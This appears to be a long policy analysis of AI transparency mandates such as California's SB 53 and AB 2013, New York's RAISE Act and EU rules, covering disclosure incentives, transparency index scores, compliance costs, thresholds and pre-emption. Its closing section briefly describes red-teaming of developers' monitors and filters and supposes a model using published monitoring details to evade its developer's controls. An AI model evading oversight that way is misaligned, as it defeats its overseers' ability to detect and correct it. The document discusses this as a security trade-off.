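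The result changes if disclosure costs $20. There is now a cut-off quality, t, at which a seller does equally well by disclosing or staying silent. Disclosing leaves that seller with t − 20. Staying silent brings in t/2, because everyone below t is also silent and buyers pay the average value of the silent sellers' products. Setting t − 20 equal to t/2 gives t = 40, so sellers below 40 never disclose. A seller at 30, for instance, would keep $10 by disclosing but gets $20 by staying silent. The cut-off is always twice the cost, so nobody would disclose at a cost of $50.

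Partial silence does not by itself justify a mandate. Buyers in this example pay $20 for silent products that are worth $20 on average. Forcing the bottom 40% to disclose would cost those sellers $20 each and save buyers nothing overall. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the research, accordingly treats whether a mandate is desirable as a further question once unravelling has failed. To justify a mandate, supporters need something the example leaves out, such as harm to people who never bought the product.

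### Why the argument fits AI poorly

The sellers in the example all know the quality of their own products, but an AI developer may not have run the relevant test. Suppose disclosure is free again, but half the sellers have never tested their products and buyers cannot tell which half. An untested product is worth $50 on average, so buyers have less reason to assume that a silent seller's product is bad. They would pay about $41 for it, and every seller whose test showed a value below $41 would stay silent. A developer that expects a bad result also has a reason not to test.

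Disclosure must also be provable, but outsiders usually cannot confirm what a system card reports. It can be expensive too, because claimants can use a developer's admissions in court. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion.

The theory's least realistic assumption is probably that buyers care about the information disclosed. Buyers want to know how capable a model is, whereas a catastrophe would mostly hurt other people. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) found that 12 of 13 developers published tests of their flagship model's capabilities, but only four tested its risks before release and reported the results when they released it. The theory predicts roughly this pattern if buyers reward information about capabilities but not about risks.

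Some evidence suggests that attentive buyers lead developers to disclose more. In the same index, the four developers that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 out of 100, more than double the average of those that sell to both businesses and consumers. A company that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask questions. But one of the four, Amazon, scored only 39, so selling to businesses does not guarantee extensive disclosure.

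Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI opposed SB 53, which also counts against full unravelling, though only weakly. If buyers already penalised developers for not publishing, the better developers would publish anyway and lose little from a mandate. But a company can be willing to publish and still object to penalties or to state rules.

### Three years of the transparency index

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the longest-running measure of what these companies publish. It consists of 100 yes-or-no questions about a company's flagship model. In the 2025 edition, 34 questions cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its risks; and 36 cover its use after release. A company gets one point for each adequate disclosure.

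Seven of the 13 companies wrote their own reports for that edition, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored each answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average. One of the index's leaders, Rishi Bommasani, also worked on the California Report and the EU's Code of Practice, so the team is not neutral about whether disclosure is desirable. However, the scores and reports are public, so anyone can check them.

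The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. The table lists some of the companies scored in 2025. Its last two columns give the share of points each company earned on five questions about risks and five about safeguards against them.

| Company | 2024 total | 2025 total | Risks, 2025 | Safeguards, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | 100% | 80% |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | 40% | 40% |
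| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | 60% | 80% |
| Google | 47 | 41 | 20% | 40% |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | 40% | 60% |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | 60% | 80% |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | 20% | 0% |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | 0% | 20% |
| xAI | Not scored | 14 | 0% | 0% |

The scores of 58 and 40.69 come from different sets of questions, so the fall between them doesn't measure how much companies stopped publishing. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same questions as the first edition, but the team rewrote them for 2025. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, 55 were new, and many of the revised ones were stricter. For example, a developer could earn a point in 2024 with any clear description of its model's capabilities, but in 2025 it had to say which capabilities it specifically trained for.

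The set of companies scored changed too. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined in 2025 and averaged about 22. Among the nine companies in both editions, the average fell from about 55 to 49, or roughly six points, compared with 17 for the overall average. Part of that smaller fall must come from the harder questions.

Some companies became more secretive. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta explained which behaviours it permitted and prohibited in Llama 2 but published nothing similar for Llama 4. Mistral's drop in score is harder to interpret because the index covered an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone could download) in 2024 and a closed model in 2025. Mistral also did not write its own report in 2025, and companies that leave this to the researchers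 tend to score lower.

*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) avoids the problem of changing questions by applying the same 24 questions from 2025 to every model. It covers only models with downloadable weights and only the first, largest stage of training. Between successive releases in ten model families, scores fell in 11 cases, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over several releases, while Llama's fell from 10 to 6 and then rose to 8.

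A model's score could also stay the same even if its developer stopped disclosing some details. OLMo 3 gained three points over OLMo 2 for new details and lost three for details no longer given. A model loses a point when its documents don't answer a question that the previous model's documents answered, even if the developer never withdrew the older documents. ChatGPT did the initial scoring, and both researchers then checked every entry. The findings show that developers often leave out details about a new model that they disclosed for the previous one, but they don't show a collapse in disclosure.

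The index also suggests how far public pressure can go without a law. When the researchers asked companies for reports in 2024, the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 questions each, which accounted for much of that year's improvement. The following year, the share of companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company that declined said its team was too busy. Another said that this kind of transparency did not suit companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers also sell to businesses.

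In October 2026, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still described the index as in its third edition. The index's scores therefore predate SB 53, so they are a reasonable baseline for voluntary publication but don't show the law's effect.

### Late and missing documents in 2025

Google was well behind schedule with the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). British lawmakers questioned the delay because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents. Meta published a model card for Llama 4 but never a technical report. Stanford HAI does not give either company's explanation.

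SB 53 would require a large developer to publish its transparency report on time. Google published its model card late. The law would not require a technical report, which Meta left out.

The companies have explained why they withhold other information. For 27 of the index's 100 questions, Anthropic said that the information was proprietary and that secrecy protected its competitive position. Google said that details of training data could help someone corrupt that data, and that figures for computing power, combined with other facts, could help competitors or attackers reconstruct its methods. These may be good reasons, but they would still apply next year, so companies are unlikely to publish this information voluntarily.

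Commercial incentives can also change quickly. In an earlier comparison of seven models, ARI's *The Murky State of Frontier AI Transparency* gave Meta's Llama 3.2 the highest score, 88.9 out of 100, against 44.7 for OpenAI's o1-preview. One explanation it offered was that Meta could be open because it did not make its money by selling access to models. By 2025 Meta's score in the Stanford-led index had halved. Customers who had relied on Meta's openness had no right to insist that it continue.

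ARI also complained about undocumented updates. Anthropic released a much improved version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without explaining what had changed, and developers started calling it Claude 3.6 to avoid confusion. Even a document that was good at launch may end up describing a model that customers no longer use.

### Did companies keep their promises?

The voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House from July 2023 are a more direct test, because there was no legal penalty for breaking them. One was to protect model weights. Wan and colleagues cite a study by Wang and others that found less evidence of compliance with this commitment than with any other. Of the 16 signatories, 11 had published nothing about protecting weights by the end of 2024.

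A company can protect its weights without publishing anything, so the finding does not prove that 11 companies broke their promises, but it does mean that the public could not tell whether they had. A year later, Wan and colleagues found that eight of their 13 companies described their measures against theft, partly because the index had prompted new disclosures. The two groups of companies differ, so these figures do not measure a trend. But Anthropic and Google both described their measures, although they cited security as a reason not to disclose information elsewhere. This suggests that companies withhold some information out of habit.

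Companies can also revise their promises. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier safety commitments. No company received a grade above C+, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). The grades reflect the institute's own view of good practice, and weakening a commitment is different from hiding information. Still, outsiders can only notice that a company has changed a commitment if the company published the original.

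Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with companies and civil society groups, reviewed more than 150 documents for its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* to see how 13 organisations report on the effects of their models after release. The leading organisations had made significant progress in sharing information about how people use their models, and moderate progress in reporting incidents and violations of their policies. The rest had made only limited progress on incidents. The two groups did about equally well on user feedback and research into effects on society.

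The public now has more information than ever about how people use AI and what it might do to jobs, but still does not know how common serious incidents are. Companies can present usage figures as evidence of success, so they have more reason to publish those than incident counts, which mostly invite criticism. Partnership on AI warns that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly send information through private channels. This would leave the public with less information even if officials received more.

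### What the leading developers already publish

An opponent of a mandate could accept nearly all of this and reply that the index covers the wrong subjects. Its 100 questions include water consumption, organisation charts and the pay of data workers, which don't show whether a model could help someone build a weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic each earned 60% of the points for risks and 80% for safeguards, the subjects that frontier laws address. Both companies reported worrying results about biological weapons in 2025, before any American law required them to.

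Safety reporting may have improved despite the overall decline. Developers' average score for openness about how they reduce risks was 31% in the 2024 index, as the California Report noted. The average for the corresponding questions in 2025 was 37%, although both the questions and the companies had changed.

The next table compares some of the index's 2025 results with what SB 53 requires. The index's questions do not match the law's wording exactly, so the comparison is approximate.

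| Information | Companies that published it, out of 13 | Required by SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | 13 | Yes, in general terms |
| Permitted and prohibited uses | 13 | Intended uses and general restrictions |
| Results of capability tests | 12 | No |
| Thresholds for unacceptable risk | 7 | Yes, for large developers |
| Outside parties hired to evaluate risks | 5 | Large developers must report the extent of outside involvement |
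| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 | Large developers must summarise catastrophic risks |
| Computing power used in the final training run | 2 | No |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 | No |

The basic report that SB 53 requires of every frontier developer seems to add little, because companies already publish most of its contents. The extra duties for large developers matter more. Anthropic and OpenAI were among the four companies that published risk results at release, but Google, Meta and xAI were not. A mandate would probably change more at those three than at Anthropic and OpenAI, which critics and legislators quote most often.

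A mandate like SB 53 would do little to make companies disclose their training data and training compute, two of the subjects on which they are most secretive. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to lead them to disclose much of this information. Developers can also release a model's weights without fully describing its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the full account of its data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source requires.

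The leading companies also published under some outside pressure. They released their 2025 cards after making promises to several governments, while California was debating SB 53 and the EU's rules were about to apply. Google added harmful manipulation to its safety framework after the EU's Code of Practice named it as a systemic risk. Nobody has observed what these companies would publish if they had no reason to expect a law, and they might well publish less.

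The evidence fits a modest version of the case for a mandate. Without a law, some developers would probably keep publishing detailed system cards for as long as it suited them, but others would not, and customers would have little power to make them. The index does not support the stronger claim that voluntary disclosure is collapsing across the industry.

### What would settle the question

Researchers could check the documentation of every frontier model released since 2024 for a fixed list of items, some required by SB 53 and some not. They would count only documents available on the model's release day, because developers often add material later. If the required items became more common after January 2026 and the others did not, the law would be the likely cause. If both became more common, the cause would more likely be something that affected all disclosure, such as public alarm about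 recent incidents.

A second comparison could use a large developer's models that fall below SB 53's compute threshold. If the developer documented these as thoroughly as its larger models, the law could not be the whole explanation. But the company might use one template for all its models, so researchers would also need to look at how it documented its smaller models before 2026.

EU law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, the subject on which voluntary disclosure is weakest. This offers a test of whether a law increases disclosure. Wan and colleagues aligned their questions with the official template for the summary and predicted that scores on training data would rise in the next edition. If scores don't rise, companies are either ignoring the duty or publishing summaries too vague to earn points.

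None of these studies would show whether companies withhold bad results, which is the behaviour the unravelling argument is about. A long system card could leave out the one test that went badly. To find out, someone would have to compare the published cards with the developers' records of every test they ran. At present, only the developers and the few outsiders they give access to could do that.

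## What compliance costs and who bears it

The cost of a disclosure duty is only the cost of the extra work it causes, so the same law costs some companies much more than others. A developer that already publishes a thorough system card has done most of the work that SB 53 requires, while one that publishes nothing has to do all of it.

### What a developer pays for

Testing is usually the largest expense. It takes specialists' time, computing power and sometimes an outside laboratory. But SB 53 does not prescribe any tests, so it adds only the cost of tests that a company runs because it must publish a summary. If a company would have tested whether its model could help with biological weapons anyway, the law does not add to the cost of that testing.

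Writing up the results costs little. Legal review costs more, and the law probably causes much of it, because a company that faces penalties for false statements will ask lawyers to check text that engineers used to publish on their own. A large developer also has to keep its framework, internal-risk summaries and reports current. Filing similar information with several authorities adds clerical work and deadlines.

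Delay could cost more than all the other compliance costs together. If a new model would earn $1 million a day and legal review of the transparency report holds up its release by ten days, the company loses up to $10 million, or less if customers buy later. But SB 53 imposes no waiting period, and a company can write the report while it tests the model, so a well-organised developer should lose few days or none.

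### Published estimates

The most detailed breakdown of compliance costs is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted stricter European rules, set out to show that developers could afford them. It estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b, a demanding draft from the European Parliament that differs from the final AI Act, and counted only work beyond what developers already did. For the smallest models, it assumed five extra staff working for three months at San Francisco salaries, and it lengthened their work by a third for each tenfold increase in training compute. It based the other figures on expert interviews and on costs in other regulated industries.

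| Added cost | Model trained with 10^24 operations | Model trained with 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Internal tests | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| Outside tests | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Technical documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €823,662 | €1,414,243 |
| Share of investment in the model | 1.34% | 0.07% |

Tests make up about three quarters of the cost for the larger model. Most of the cost in the third row is for a quality management system, the internal procedures that show a company follows the rules. The European Commission had estimated that technical documentation for a high-risk AI system would cost only €20,000 to €30,000.

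The Future Society's estimates of compliance costs as a share of investment are probably too low, because they assign the full price of the chips to a single model, although a company can reuse them. The estimate for GPT-4 was 0.22%. If only a quarter of the hardware cost were assigned to GPT-4, the share would be about 0.7%, which is still small. The estimates also leave out any losses from delay.

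The estimate for New York comes from Rinehart (2025), who argued against the RAISE Act for the American Enterprise Institute in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*. He asked several leading language models to read the bill and estimate the hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. That version of the bill included audits and compulsory testing procedures that the final law dropped, so complying with the law should take less time. A language model's guess is weak evidence, and Rinehart himself took the wide range as a sign of how uncertain the cost was.

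His figures are nevertheless modest. At $148 an hour, a rate he uses elsewhere for cybersecurity consultants, the first year would cost about $158,000 to $416,000. Even if outside lawyers did all the work at an assumed $1,000 an hour, the highest estimate would be $2.8 million.

Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed that developers of advanced models report to it every quarter. It expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each if there were 15. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that three trade associations called this estimate much too low. Rinehart also used language models to estimate the first-year hours for the same rule, and got 280, 380 and 1,140. Officials' estimates of paperwork have a poor record. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by Congress's auditors, which found one estimate that was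 too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

SB 53's sponsors told legislators that the bill's demands on large companies were minimal compared with what those companies already did voluntarily, but they did not give a dollar figure. California's Department of Justice expected to need about $2 million a year for eight staff and outside consultants, according to the Senate floor analysis of the bill. That estimate includes the cost of reviewing incident reports, a task the final law gave to the Office of Emergency Services.

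NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, claimed in *NC Testimony opposing Illinois SB 315* (2026) that neither developers nor the auditing profession could feasibly meet the audit requirement by January 2028. If few auditing firms are qualified by then, they will be able to charge high fees, so audits may be the most expensive part of the Illinois law.

*How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports an estimate by Germany's Federal Statistical Office that compliance costs roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year, but the estimate is for a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, and not for a general-purpose model. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage judged the EU draft's heaviest requirements mostly feasible for big companies, though he added that this did not mean all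 was well.

A group that wanted to show the cost of compliance was negligible and a critic who thought legislators had underestimated it both arrived at figures between a few hundred thousand and a few million dollars a year, which is a minor expense for the largest developers. None of these figures comes from a developer's accounts after a year under SB 53, which would be much better evidence.

### Why the same bill hurts a small firm more

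The framework a developer needs does not grow in proportion to its revenue, so compliance takes a larger share of revenue at smaller companies. For example, if compliance cost every developer $2 million a year, it would take 0.4% of revenue at a company with $500 million and 10% at a company with $20 million. The smaller company might have to give up several engineers to cover the cost.

Perault, whose firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in start-ups, expects disclosure duties to divert small companies from building products. A large platform may have thousands of lawyers, while a start-up may have none. In the long run, he expects the duties to concentrate the market among companies that can afford to comply.

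The reasoning is sound, but few start-ups could train a frontier model. The Future Society put the investment needed to train a model with 10^26 operations at almost €2 billion in 2023, mostly for hardware. A company that can raise that much can afford $2 million for compliance, even if it has almost no sales yet. But computing power is getting cheaper, so smaller companies will cross the threshold over time unless legislators raise it.

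California added a revenue threshold as further protection. In 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed $100 million, to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, and the final law set it at $500 million. In the illustration, the smallest company with the full set of duties therefore spends 0.4% of its revenue on them instead of 2%. Perault's objection is stronger against AB 2013, the training-data law, which has no threshold.

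### Whom the thresholds miss and catch

Legislators want to cover dangerous models whose developers can afford to comply. They cannot measure danger or ability to pay directly, so they rely on proxies, and each proxy misclassifies different cases.

| Test for coverage | Where it appears | Whom it may miss | Whom it may catch by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | All three state laws; EU | Developers of efficient models with the same abilities | Developers of older models that smaller ones have overtaken |
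| Annual revenue | Heavier duties in the three states | A richly funded developer with few sales | A small laboratory owned by a large company |
| Spending on training | Michigan's H.B. 4668, a bill | Developers that train capable models cheaply | Developers of costly but unremarkable models |
| Choice by officials | EU | Developers of models nobody has examined | Developers whose models officials misjudge |

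Even counting the covered models is hard. The European think tank interface found that about 33 models exceeded the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in 2025, although the Code of Practice's safety chapter was meant to cover only 5 to 15 companies at a time. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS later counted about 18 such models as of May 2026, and only three above the American threshold of 10^26: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. The number of models above the EU threshold should have grown between the two counts, so their methods must differ. Few developers publish their training compute, and the true number above 10^26 may well be higher than three.

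Open-weight developers can fall on either side of the revenue threshold for reasons unrelated to risk. Meta qualifies as a large developer because of its advertising business, even if it earns nothing from its models. An independent laboratory that gave away an equally capable model and was funded by donations would have to give California only the basic report. Yet an open release can be more dangerous than a closed one, because the developer cannot withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. The developer also cannot directly see how people use their copies, which makes incidents harder to detect and report.

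Most firms that adapt others' models fall outside the frontier laws. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that a company does not become a frontier developer in New York merely by using, hosting or building applications on another company's model. Retraining a model is less straightforward, because the compute count includes both the original training and later fine-tuning, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. If a company takes an open model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and adds 3 × 10^25 of its own, the result, at 1.1 × 10^26, is a frontier model, even though neither company did enough training alone to cross the threshold. Whether either company has to document the model could be disputed.

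SB 53 defines a developer by the computing power it used or intends to use, so a start-up that removes the safeguards from an existing frontier model with very little computing power probably doesn't have to publish a transparency report. This exempts thousands of groups that adapt models harmlessly, but also a few dangerous ones.

Legislators can correct some of these mistakes by changing the thresholds. The EU's AI Office can directly designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. California considered but dropped a weaker version, in which the attorney general would have reported to the legislature on risks from smaller developers, but covering those developers would have required a new law. CSIS calls California's approach slower but more democratic.

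### Delayed releases and competition with China

The Trump administration wants the United States to win the AI race against China and sees many state rules as an obstacle. Documentation duties could slow American developers by using up money or delaying releases. The money is too little to matter at this scale. A company that spent $2 million a year on compliance and $2 billion on a model would need to save 0.1% on the model to offset a year of compliance.

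The more serious possibility is that documentation rules may delay releases. Neither Perault nor Rinehart names a model that such a rule held back, but both were writing before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in 2026 and the later federal export controls had other causes. Evidence that a disclosure law delayed a model would need to show that the model had passed its developer's tests and that only unfinished paperwork was holding up its release. Internal release schedules would show this, and developers that object to the laws have a good reason to publish them.

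The state laws do not exempt Chinese companies. New York's law covers frontier developers that develop, deploy or operate a model in the state, so a Chinese company that offered a large enough model there would have to produce the same documents as OpenAI. But most Chinese companies may fall below the threshold, since none of the three models that CSIS lists above 10^26 operations is Chinese.

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have covered distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, if their computing cost at least $5 million. CSIS thinks the clause was probably a response to DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025. R1 reportedly cost only $6 million to train, although the work leading up to it seems to have cost far more. New York dropped the clause, perhaps because developers might make small, powerful models by other methods. Michigan's bill would still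 cover a developer that spent $5 million on one model and $100 million on all its models in a year.

Documentation laws are also hard to enforce against a company with no American office or assets, because a state attorney general cannot easily collect a penalty from it. If that company publishes its model's weights, an American firm can host the model for customers in New York without becoming a frontier developer itself, and the customers may never see a transparency report. American developers can therefore fairly complain of unequal treatment. Their disadvantage is roughly the compliance cost plus the value of whatever competitors learn from the documents. Exempting American companies would remove this disadvantage, but so would requiring the host to obtain a transparency report for the foreign model.

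### One model, many state laws

The administration's main domestic objection is that companies should not have to follow 50 different laws. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in January that the president's order against state AI laws was meant partly to spare start-ups from many different state rules (Roll Call, *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics*, 2026). But the frontier laws impose their heavier duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so the concern about start-ups applies much better to other state AI laws.

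Compliance costs depend less on the number of states with rules than on how much those rules overlap. Suppose a large developer spends $2 million to comply in its first state and can reuse 90% of that work in each additional one. Ten more states would add $200,000 each, for a total of $4 million. If the developer could reuse nothing, the total would be $22 million, or 4.4% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million.

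So far, the state laws are similar enough to keep the cost of complying with several of them fairly low. New York's law still differs from California's, for example in the deadlines and penalties compared in the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), but it does not require a different public report. Besides an audit, Illinois requires large developers to send monthly updates to employees who report a danger and quarterly summaries to directors and officers, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes. A Massachusetts bill uses California's thresholds, but a Michigan bill sets its own. The Reason Foundation warns that five or ten more states with their own definitions would make compliance much harder, and recommends that states use a common one.

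The largest cost estimate in this debate has little to do with documentation of frontier models. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which opposed SB 53, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions and covers all kinds of state AI laws, including those on hiring software and chatbots, so it doesn't measure how much removing a few transparency laws for the largest developers would save.

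At a debate in December 2026, CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, said that inconsistent rules weigh most on smaller businesses and could lead some services to withdraw from certain states. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that his example was online safety, where some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. A company may be unable to obey both rules, whereas a developer facing different state deadlines for incident reports can meet them all by following the shortest.

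### Federal attempts to replace state laws

Congress can override state laws, which lawyers call pre-emption, but it has not yet done so for AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

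An executive order can start lawsuits and withhold some funds, but it cannot repeal a state statute. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has made this point against each federal attempt to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In February 2026 the administration also applied direct pressure, writing to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a transparency bill with the same compute threshold as California's, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

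The June 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan offered federal rules in exchange for a three-year freeze on state rules about how companies build models, but not on those about how people use them. Large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor every six months, twice as often as in Illinois. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A large developer might therefore pay more under the federal law than under the three state laws together.

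Two software trade groups supported the draft anyway, which suggests that they valued uniform rules or the freeze on new ones. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, criticised the pre-emption. So did 203 state lawmakers from 42 states.

The sponsors split the draft into smaller bills. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July with two other members from each party. The bill keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but lets the Commerce Department adjust it, and requires only the very largest developers to hire independent verifiers (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.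 Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters under the bill. The June draft would also have pre-empted AB 2013 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and on the 19th Trahan proposed changing the bill to "floor preemption", under which the federal law would set a minimum and stricter state laws would remain in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would also require disclosures and audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

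A federal ceiling would limit what companies spend on compliance, but it would stop states from responding to new dangers. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI". A federal floor would let states respond, but it would leave companies with much the same state laws as before, and possibly a federal one too. A court or agency would also have to decide whether a state law was more protective than the federal one, even when each was stricter on different points. For example, a state might require incident reports within 24 hours but no audits.

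## Trade secrets, dangerous details and constitutional limits

Developers object to mandatory documentation because of what it could reveal as well as what it costs. It might show rivals how to build better models or attackers how to get around safeguards, and a company cannot take back such information once others have read it. xAI, which makes the Grok models, also argues that the US Constitution entitles it to withhold information.

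### What makes information a trade secret

A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known, and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep confidential. Sokhansanj explains in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026) that whether a disclosure law exposes trade secrets depends on how much detail it demands. Every developer assumes that its rivals train on public web pages, so disclosing this reveals nothing new. But a list of the sites a developer used, along with its rules for discarding bad pages, could well be a trade secret.

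Some parts of a full system card would be worth much more to a rival than others. The names of data sources can be valuable because a rival can often buy the same data. If a developer disclosed that it had licensed a scientific publisher's archive, a rival could license the same archive or try to outbid the developer at the next renewal. A rival would probably gain more from learning how much computer code, mathematics and ordinary prose the model was trained on, and what data the developer threw out. Mondaq reports that many companies regard the choice and cleaning of their data as their "secret recipe", which they found through costly experiments.

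Training compute reveals less by itself. It gives a rough idea of what a model cost, and it may show a rival that somebody has found a more efficient method, but not what the method is. Combined with other figures it reveals more. For a large language model, a common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N is the number of weights the model uses for each piece of text, and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) it trained on. If a developer published a compute figure of 3 × 10^26 operations and a data size of 25 trillion tokens, anyone could work out that N is about 2 trillion. If it gave the data size only as 10 to 50 trillion tokens, N could be anywhere from 1 trillion to 5 trillion. So Google's worry about publishing compute figures is reasonable, but a range gives a good deal of protection. AB 2013, California's training-data law, allows ranges.

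A rival's engineers could make the most direct use of the architecture and the training method. The architecture is the design of the model's network, including the number of layers of calculation and how they connect. The training method includes the order of the training stages and how the developer rewards good answers. Outsiders cannot easily work out either from the finished product. Neither of California's laws requires developers to describe them, apart from AB 2013's general questions about data cleaning and synthetic data. The EU requires developers to document both but not to publish them.

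Test results are much less useful to a competitor. A rival can buy access to a released model and run most capability tests itself, and trade secret law allows people to learn what they can by studying a product. Results from a version without safeguards are harder to obtain, but they show how dangerous the model is, not how to build it. Information about unreleased models is more sensitive. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, warn that details of a company's internal models could alert competitors to a new training run well before release.

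A rival could also copy a well-described safeguard, but that would benefit the public. A better reason to keep some safeguards secret is that attackers also read system cards.

### Why training data meet the most resistance

xAI sued California over AB 2013 on 29 December 2025. Its frontier AI framework, the kind of document that SB 53 requires, is dated the following day. OpenAI and Anthropic had likewise published worrying test results voluntarily, while nearly every developer kept quiet about its data.

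This difference is partly commercial, since a dataset is easier to copy than a test score is to exploit, and partly about lawsuits. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), if an illustrator suspects that Grok trained on her drawings, an AB 2013 summary may give her a data source and a collection period to check. Trade secret law does not protect a company from lawsuits by people whose work it used. But a list of sources can interest both competitors and claimants, so outsiders cannot tell which a developer is more worried about.

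The wording of the two laws also matters. AB 2013 has no redaction clause, and it covers models released since January 2022, more than two years before the law passed. Developers had chosen some of the training data for those models with no reason to expect they would have to describe it. SB 53 applies to new releases and lets developers redact trade secrets.

AB 2013 seems to have exposed few secrets so far. Mondaq notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both posted statements without naming specific datasets, and Popular AI reports that xAI's statement also describes its data in broad groups. The trade-secret objection would become much stronger if California's attorney general decided that such statements were too general.

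### What an attacker could learn

A criminal can use published test results to choose which model to use or steal, such as one whose system card shows much stronger results in cyberattacks than the others. A detailed account of the test could also show the criminal which instructions and tools bring out the model's abilities, which testers often have to find for themselves.

Details of safeguards are more directly useful to attackers. Charnock and colleagues point out that describing a company's monitoring, how it tests that monitoring or how it protects against theft could expose weaknesses. They distinguish these safeguards from alignment practices, meaning the training that shapes how a model behaves. Descriptions of alignment practices generally reveal no specific weakness. A developer can safely publish the principles it trains a model to follow, or say that a filter blocks questions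 about dangerous viruses, but it should be more careful with examples of questions the filter missed.

Published descriptions of how companies monitor their models could also end up in the training data for new models, because developers train on text from the internet. A model inclined to evade its developer's controls might then have learned which behavior the monitors flag.

It isn't clear how much a system card adds to what attackers can learn by experimenting with a public model. Secrecy also weakens security, because outsiders find faults that the developer missed. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. British and American government testers used non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters to find ways round them, and the companies then strengthened their defences. In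 both cases a few trusted people saw the details, which is a good argument for controlled access but not for publishing everything.

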